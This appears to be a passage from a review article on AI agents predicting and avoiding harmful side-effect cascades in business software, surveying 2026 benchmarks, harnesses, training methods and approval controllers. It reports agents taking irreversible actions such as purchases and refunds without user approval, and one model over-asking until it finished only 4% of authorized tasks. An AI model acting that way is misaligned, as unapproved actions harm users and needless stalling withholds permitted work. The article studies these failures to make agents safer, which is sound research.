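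All the workflow results come from one free ServiceNow developer instance filled with mock data. Gupta and colleagues expect the lessons to carry over to other business software because hidden workflows operate similarly there. Agents could plausibly have the same basic difficulty there, since any system with unseen rules can surprise them. But the percentages depend on this instance's rules and on the decision to leave the platform's bookkeeping tables out of the logs.

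Commercial interests could influence the choice of tests. World of Workflows was written by eight people at the company Skyfall AI and concludes that businesses need a new kind of agent that learns how a system behaves. A company developing such agents would benefit from a benchmark on which existing ones fail. OpenAI has the opposite incentive when it tests a model it is about to sell. SABENCH and VeriHarm-Bench come mainly from university researchers, who have less obvious commercial reasons to favor a particular result. Publishing the materials helps in each case. The code for setting up the World of Workflows environment and running its tests is public, so others can repeat the tests with newer models or add the missing condition in which agents can read the rules.

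## Training agents to anticipate cascades

To avoid a harmful cascade, an agent has to predict what its action will set off, use that prediction when deciding what to do, and hold back when it can't predict reliably. Training can improve one of these skills without the others. An agent may correctly list every record that a write will change and then make the write anyway. An agent that always asks before deleting anything may still assign asset D to User X, because the assignment doesn't look dangerous.

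Several studies from 2026 try to improve these skills. Some measure only whether predictions got better, and others measure whether agents acted more safely.

### Learning from recorded cascades

World of Workflows showed that models predict cascades badly when they haven't seen the rules. It left open whether training on similar cascades or letting models read the rules would help. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), at ServiceNow and the Montreal research institute Mila, tested both in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*

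They describe a company's software with the formula

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c)$$

The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on the current state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the configuration $c$, which contains all the business rules, workflows and policies that one company has installed. A world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, usually learns under a single fixed $c$. In business software, administrators keep changing $c$, but the platform stores it as ordinary records, so an agent with the right permissions can read it.

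For training data, Nair and colleagues built 64 simulated organizations in six industries and three sizes, each with its own selection from 1,596 patterns of business rules. They carried out actions on live ServiceNow installations and took the results from the audit log. After filtering, they had 27,243 transitions, each consisting of a starting state, an action and the fields that changed. The real platform ran the rules, so the data contain no simulator errors.

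CascadeBench, a test by Nair and colleagues, uses invented tables so that a model can't rely on what it remembers about ServiceNow. In each example, one action sets off three to seven business rules, and the model has to predict which fields change. The score is IoU, as in World of Workflows. The strict version requires the correct new value, and a looser version requires only the correct table and field. They also sort the changes into three tiers of difficulty.

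| Tier | What determines the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | default values in the table's definition | a new user account starts out active |
| 2 | business rules that trigger one another | raising a ticket's priority assigns it to someone, starts a timer and creates an escalation record |
| 3 | the order in which the platform happens to run things | two rules write different values to the same field |

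They then fine-tuned three open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters on the recorded transitions. They compared two of these models' results on held-out cases from the same collection and on CascadeBench. Gemma-4-31B reached a strict IoU of 91.6% on the held-out cases and 41.3% on CascadeBench, while Qwen-3.6-27B reached 82.0% and 40.5%. Without fine-tuning, the two models scored 38.0% and 39.0% respectively on CascadeBench, so fine-tuning added only 3.3 and 1.5 points there.

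The drop is more striking because the models had the relevant business rules in their prompts throughout. They had learned how cascades usually went in the simulated organizations, but they hadn't become much better at working out the effects of an unfamiliar rule. The SafeLife experiments didn't include a test like this, with changed rules.

The third model, Qwen-3.5-27B, improved from 40.4% to 50.9% on CascadeBench, the best result in the study. Its looser score hardly changed (60.9% to 61.5%), so training taught it to predict values more accurately but not to find more of the fields that change. Nobody knows why this model retained more of what it learned in training than the other two, and with only three models, the difference could be due to chance.

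### Looking for the rules

Without the rules in the prompt, every model fell to about 10%, fine-tuned or not. Nair and colleagues also tested "discovery agents", which start without the rules but can look them up. Their only tool queries the platform's tables, and they can use it up to 15 times per prediction, but they don't carry out the action.

| Access to the business rules | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
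|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| The agent looks them up | 32.1% | 32.0% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| The prompt contains them | 41.8% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 41.4% |

Letting an agent look up the rules closed about 70% of the gap between giving it none and giving it all of them. At User X's company, such an agent would search for rules that run when an asset assignment changes and find the clearance rule. It would then search for rules that run when a clearance changes, find the removal rule, and check which assets User X holds. A model trained on the company's past assignments might have had no examples of this cascade if nobody had held four assets before.

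The habit of looking for rules carries over from one company to another because it doesn't depend on what the rules are, while knowledge of particular rules helps only where another company has similar ones. This is a good reason to teach agents to search, but Nair and colleagues didn't train any model to do so. The frontier models searched when given a prompt and a tool. The fine-tuned open models did worse with the same tool, at 28.8%, 21.5% and 12.5%, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tool use in models of this size. They name training on retrieval as the next step.

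A smaller analysis of 37 cases separates the tiers. Without the rules, the frontier models scored 56% to 58% on tier 1 and almost nothing on tiers 2 and 3. With lookup, they scored about 64% on tier 2, close to their score with the rules in the prompt, so they found the right tables and fields nearly as often as they would have with perfect information. The 64% is much higher than the 32% above because it uses the looser score. On tier 3, where the strict score applies, they scored 47% to 55% with lookup and 56% to 60% with the rules in the prompt.

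Even when given every relevant rule, the frontier models got no higher than 42% on the strict score. Nair and colleagues examined two cascades by hand to find out why. In one, an agent marks a supplier's invoice as fully matched, which triggers six rules and changes 44 fields. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly, for an IoU of 15/51, or 29%. In both cascades, it caught 75% to 85% of the changes from the first two rules but only 4% to 11% of those from later rules. It also tended to omit newly created records, each of which adds 7 to 12 changes, and to update only one record when a rule loops over several.

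Two cascades are too few to generalize from, but the pattern fits the World of Workflows results, where models lost track as changes accumulated. It also partly answers the question that benchmark left open. Models do so badly without the rules because they can't see what their actions will trigger, and much of the remaining failure comes from difficulty tracing long chains. Newer models may trace long chains better.

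Lookup also helped on World of Workflows itself. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's IoU from 40% to 45% for single actions and from 11% to 20% for sequences of five actions. All these results concern prediction. No agent in the study had to decide whether to go ahead with an action, so we can't tell whether the ones that predicted a harmful cascade would have stopped.

### When the rules can't be read

A discovery agent that lacks permission to read the rules has no advantage over a model with only a prompt. Granting that permission conflicts with ordinary security practice, which limits an agent to the access its task requires. An agent that assigns equipment needs to write to the asset table, and few administrators would think to let it read the scripts behind the user table as well. Read access to rules carries some risk, since it shows an attacker how the system works, but an agent that can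 write to tables and can't read the rules is the most likely to start a cascade by accident.

Other rules aren't in the configuration. The shop that ordered twenty coffee machines could let an agent read its purchasing rules, but the supplier's rules are in another company's software, and a help desk technician's habits may not be written down anywhere. Tier 3 effects depend on timing inside the platform, which no configuration record shows. Nair and colleagues also tested only ServiceNow, which stores rules in an unusually convenient form for this method. When an agent can't read the rules, it has to work them out from what happens.

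### Working out hidden rules by experiment

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, built a system that does this. The system, E-Ledger, is a harness, which is the software around a language model that manages its context, its tools and any checks on its actions. E-Ledger keeps a list of hidden rules and a running record of the current task, such as who holds which asset, without changing the model's parameters. Before each action, a program compares the proposed action with the company's policies and allows it, blocks it or asks for more information.

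The list of hidden rules starts empty, and a second system, WorldAbduct, fills it during a separate training phase. A language model reads earlier runs and looks for changes that no tool response reported. If a field was false before an action and true several steps later, the model suggests which action caused the change and under what condition. Another agent then tests the suggestion by acting in a fresh copy of the environment.

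Testing matters because the first guess can be wrong. In one case, the evidence suggested that the platform raised the cost of assets above $10,000. The agent tried cheaper assets and found that the platform altered their costs too. The platform changes the cost when someone creates the asset, and a later correction stays in place. Across four models, WorldAbduct ran 64 such tests. It confirmed 50 suggestions, accepted 8 more after revising them, and left 6 unresolved. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 recorded facts with the benchmark's actual workflows and found 49 fully correct. The other five had the right mechanism but missed part of its conditions.

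They then measured safe completion, meaning success without a broken policy, on 20 tasks from World of Workflows.

| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger before training | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Behavior improved a lot here. WorldAbduct also adjusts other parts of the harness, so the table alone doesn't show how much the hidden rules contributed. But when Gao and colleagues removed only the list of rules from GLM-5.3-Flash's finished harness, safe completion fell from 75% to 40%. When they instead removed the program that checks policies, it fell by just 5 points. For this model at least, learning the platform's hidden rules mattered far more than stricter enforcement.

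When the researchers let WorldAbduct record its suggested rules without testing them, the agent completed as many tasks as before, but the share of tasks without a policy violation fell from 95% to 85%. Some of the untested rules were too broad and others too narrow.

Each of the 20 tasks counts for 5 percentage points. WorldAbduct beat MemoHarness, the best competing method for improving the harness, by one to three tasks. The comparison with the plain agents is much more reliable.

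The bigger limitation is that the hidden rules were the same in training and testing. World of Workflows has five variants of each type of task, and Gao and colleagues trained on two, used one to select changes, and tested on the other two. The results show that an agent can learn one company's rules well enough to act on them, but not what happens when an administrator changes a rule the next week. E-Ledger would then check each action against an outdated list, much as AWS's delayed Enactor worked from an outdated plan.

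The training phase also used feedback from the benchmark's evaluator about goals and violations. A company would need its own way to detect violations, many of which go unnoticed. It would also need a copy of its system for the experiments, because an agent that tested its theories in the live database would cause the cascades it was trying to learn about.

### Rejecting actions with bad predicted outcomes

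E-Ledger relies on written policies to turn knowledge into safer actions. A more general approach is to simulate every available action and discard those that lead to a bad state. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) studied which kind of predictive model makes this work. The paper's motivating example is an agent that changes a database's structure as requested but silently removes a constraint that other services rely on.

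The experiments use small artificial systems instead of real software. Each has 10 or 20 variables, and a variable's next value depends on the current values of a few others plus some noise. An action sets one variable to a chosen value, and the effect spreads from the next step on. The planner gets six possible actions, simulates each for three steps, and discards any that would push a designated safety variable past its limit. It then picks the remaining action that does most for the goal. It does nothing if no actions remain, and in a quarter of the cases no action is safe.

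Madapathi's main model learns a causal graph, a map of which variables directly influence which others, with a separate small network for each variable. When an action sets a variable, the model replaces that variable's mechanism with the chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The comparison models receive the action as another input and have to learn its effects. The score is 0 for a planner that simulates with the true equations and 1 for a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

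| Predictive model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set at once | 20 variables, one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without a causal graph | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal graph over learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

In the simplest setting, the causal model's advantage is within the noise, since it was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The middle column tests the models with two variables set at once, which none of them had seen during training. The causal model can combine two effects that it learned separately, and it was safer than every alternative in at least 13 of 15 pairs. This ability is useful because a footprint measure misses combined effects, among others.

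The model in the last row has the same basic design but fails badly. It first converts its observations into latent variables that it learns itself, then learns a causal graph over those. An action on the third observed variable then changes the third latent variable, which may represent something else. The model still predicts ordinary transitions fairly well, so the error appears mainly when it simulates a new action several steps ahead. Madapathi concludes that choosing the right variables matters more than the formal treatment of actions, and suggests database fields as natural candidates.

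However, knowing the structure isn't enough. A model with the true graph still scored 0.24 on the 10-variable systems, hardly better than the model with the learned graph. The rest of the error came from noisy observations and imprecise estimates of how strongly each variable affects the next.

The paper also withdraws its first version's main claim, that the causal model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi reran the experiments and found that the causal model had learned an empty graph every time. The test hadn't exposed this because each action set the safety or goal variable directly, so there was no downstream effect to predict. The Transformer had failed because the test used values outside its training range. With values inside the range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. Krakovna and colleagues'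 three main gridworlds had a similar gap.

In the corrected version, better prediction did lead to safer choices. But that link was built in, because the planner always discards any action it predicts will cross the limit. A language model has no such fixed rule unless someone adds one. The artificial systems also suit the causal model unusually well, and the study includes no language models, so we can't yet conclude much from it about agents in real software.

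### Training a model to ask before acting

Training can also try to make a language model give more weight to the effects of its actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tries this with EffectWorld, a simulated office that labels every tool by its effect. The labels distinguish tools that only read data, tools that make changes someone can correct later, and tools that take irreversible actions, such as deleting an event or sending an email. In the training examples, the agent proposes each irreversible action and waits for the user's approval.

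Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without approval in 498 office tasks. After training, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

The researchers then gave the model an online shop's tools, which were new to it. Training also raised its success rate on these tasks, from 74% to between 79% and 83%. But unapproved purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks, depending on the training data. When a user wanted to buy something, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, while the untrained model usually asked. The training apparently tied the habit of asking to particular office tools and weakened the model's existing, more general caution.

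One likely reason is that the model received each tool's name, description and inputs, but not the label for its effect. The researchers added the effects to the descriptions and renamed some tools so that the model couldn't rely on names alone. Unapproved actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which may be due to chance.

Training on examples of what not to do worked little better. One method, which trains the model to prefer a good action over a bad one, cut unapproved actions in the shop to 5, but the success rate fell by almost 17 percentage points. Another set of examples taught the model to decline more reliably when none of its tools suited the request, but its unapproved actions rose to 64. Declining unsuitable requests is evidently a different habit from asking before risky actions, and training one can damage the other.

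This study measures behavior, which improved on familiar tools and got worse on new ones. It covers only the effects that a tool's designer has declared. Assigning an asset would count as a change that someone can correct later, so even a perfectly trained model would assign D without asking, and the loss of C would be unexpected.

### Holding back when prediction fails

An agent that can't foresee the consequences of an action could wait, ask or hand the decision to someone else. Madapathi's planner refuses to act when it predicts harm from every option. But it doesn't measure how reliable its predictions are, so it goes ahead if it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless.

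Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that current practice discourages caution. Most benchmarks reward completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right scores as well as one that checked, and an agent that stops to ask may score zero. They propose "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific next step. Three conditions trigger it:

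- Required information is missing. A user asks for a bonus for Sarah without saying which Sarah or how much, and the agent asks.
- The agent can't confirm the current state, for example because a tool gave an unclear reply. It makes one limited check, and hands the task to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- Nobody has approved this particular high-impact step. The agent describes exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval.

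The evaluation tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and server operations. The agent should pause in 120 of these and proceed in the other 24, where the user had supplied everything it needed.

| Where the caution comes from | Hazardous actions stopped | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | 51–80% | 25–92% |
| An instruction in the prompt | 63–83% | 4–83% |
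| A check outside the model | 88–91% | 75–92% |

With the instruction, some models completed very few authorized actions. GPT-4o completed 79% of them without it and 4% with it, because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. The external check, in which a separate model judges just before each tool call whether the user has approved the action, did better on both counts for almost every model. Only 24 scenarios were authorized, so each one accounts for about 4 percentage points.

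These agents behaved more safely because the software around the model held them back, using requirements that someone had written for each tool. No model learned to do this itself. The check on the current state is the one relevant to cascades. If someone had listed User X's clearance as a state to confirm, the check could have stopped the agent from assigning E. It couldn't have stopped the agent from assigning D, since the agent had all the information the tool required, an accurate record and permission to act. The check also retries at most five times, half a second apart, so it would miss changes made by a nightly job, or the 90-second delays that misled agents in Li's experiments.

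Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, address a related question, which is how much checking each action deserves. Their controller considers several options, such as running the action directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox or asking a person to approve it. For each option $m$ it calculates

$$J(m) = \gamma_m\, p\, c + \lambda\, k(m) + \mu\, q(m)$$

and chooses the lowest result. Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the action is wrong, $c$ is how bad that would be on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that the option fails to catch. The other terms are the costs of computing time and of interrupting people.

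Suppose a search and a payment each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with consequences rated 0.1 and 0.8. Under the paper's standard settings, running the search directly has a penalty of 0.02, compared with 0.028 for verifying it. For the payment, the penalties are 0.16 for running it directly, 0.087 for verification and 0.060 for human approval. The controller therefore runs the search and holds the payment for a person to approve. It also allows only some options for an irreversible action.

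In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared this with a controller that had the same options and computing budget but used only the probability of error. The share of task runs with a seriously harmful error fell from 14.8% to 7.0%. A simpler controller that ranked actions by $p$ times $c$ did about as well, at 5.8%, but required 45% more human approvals. When the controller could only verify actions, reversible or not, the rate rose to 15.5%.

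The simulation assumed what share of errors each option would catch, such as 96% for human approval. The controller could also abstain but never did, so the simulation didn't test that option. The results therefore show how to divide up scrutiny if the estimates and assumptions are right, but they aren't evidence that agents would do less damage in practice.

The controller would also miss an unknown cascade, because the cascade would change neither the estimated chance of error nor the estimated consequence. CASEL bases the consequence on a fixed severity for each tool and on the size of the action, such as the number of records. Like POLAR's tiers, those severities come from what someone knew in advance. Assigning one laptop would look like a small, reversible edit. If the controller put the chance of error at 5% and the consequence at 0.2, the expected loss would be 0.01, and the assignment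 would run directly. A sandbox with the company's real rules would reveal the cascade, but the controller uses a sandbox only for actions that already look risky.

A better trigger would be evidence that the agent's knowledge is incomplete. An agent that is denied access when it looks for business rules has learned that there may be rules it can't take into account, and it could treat this as a reason to ask an administrator. None of these studies tests this approach, which would combine Nair and colleagues' lookup with Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's pause. It would still fail for rules that the agent has no reason to suspect.

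### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the company's description around five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

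OpenAI had made similar requests before. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes in execution. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

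Frontier models scored roughly three times as high on CascadeBench when they looked up the rules, so a cascade that is unforeseeable at first can become foreseeable after a few queries. A duty to account for foreseeable consequences is therefore much more demanding if it also requires the agent to look for them.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as a detailed account of the values and behavior the company intends, with a crucial role in training. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses it to produce training data, such as conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. Training on such data can change how much weight a model gives to side effects and how readily it stops to ask. It can't teach the model a particular company's business rules,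 which administrators may write or change long after training ends.
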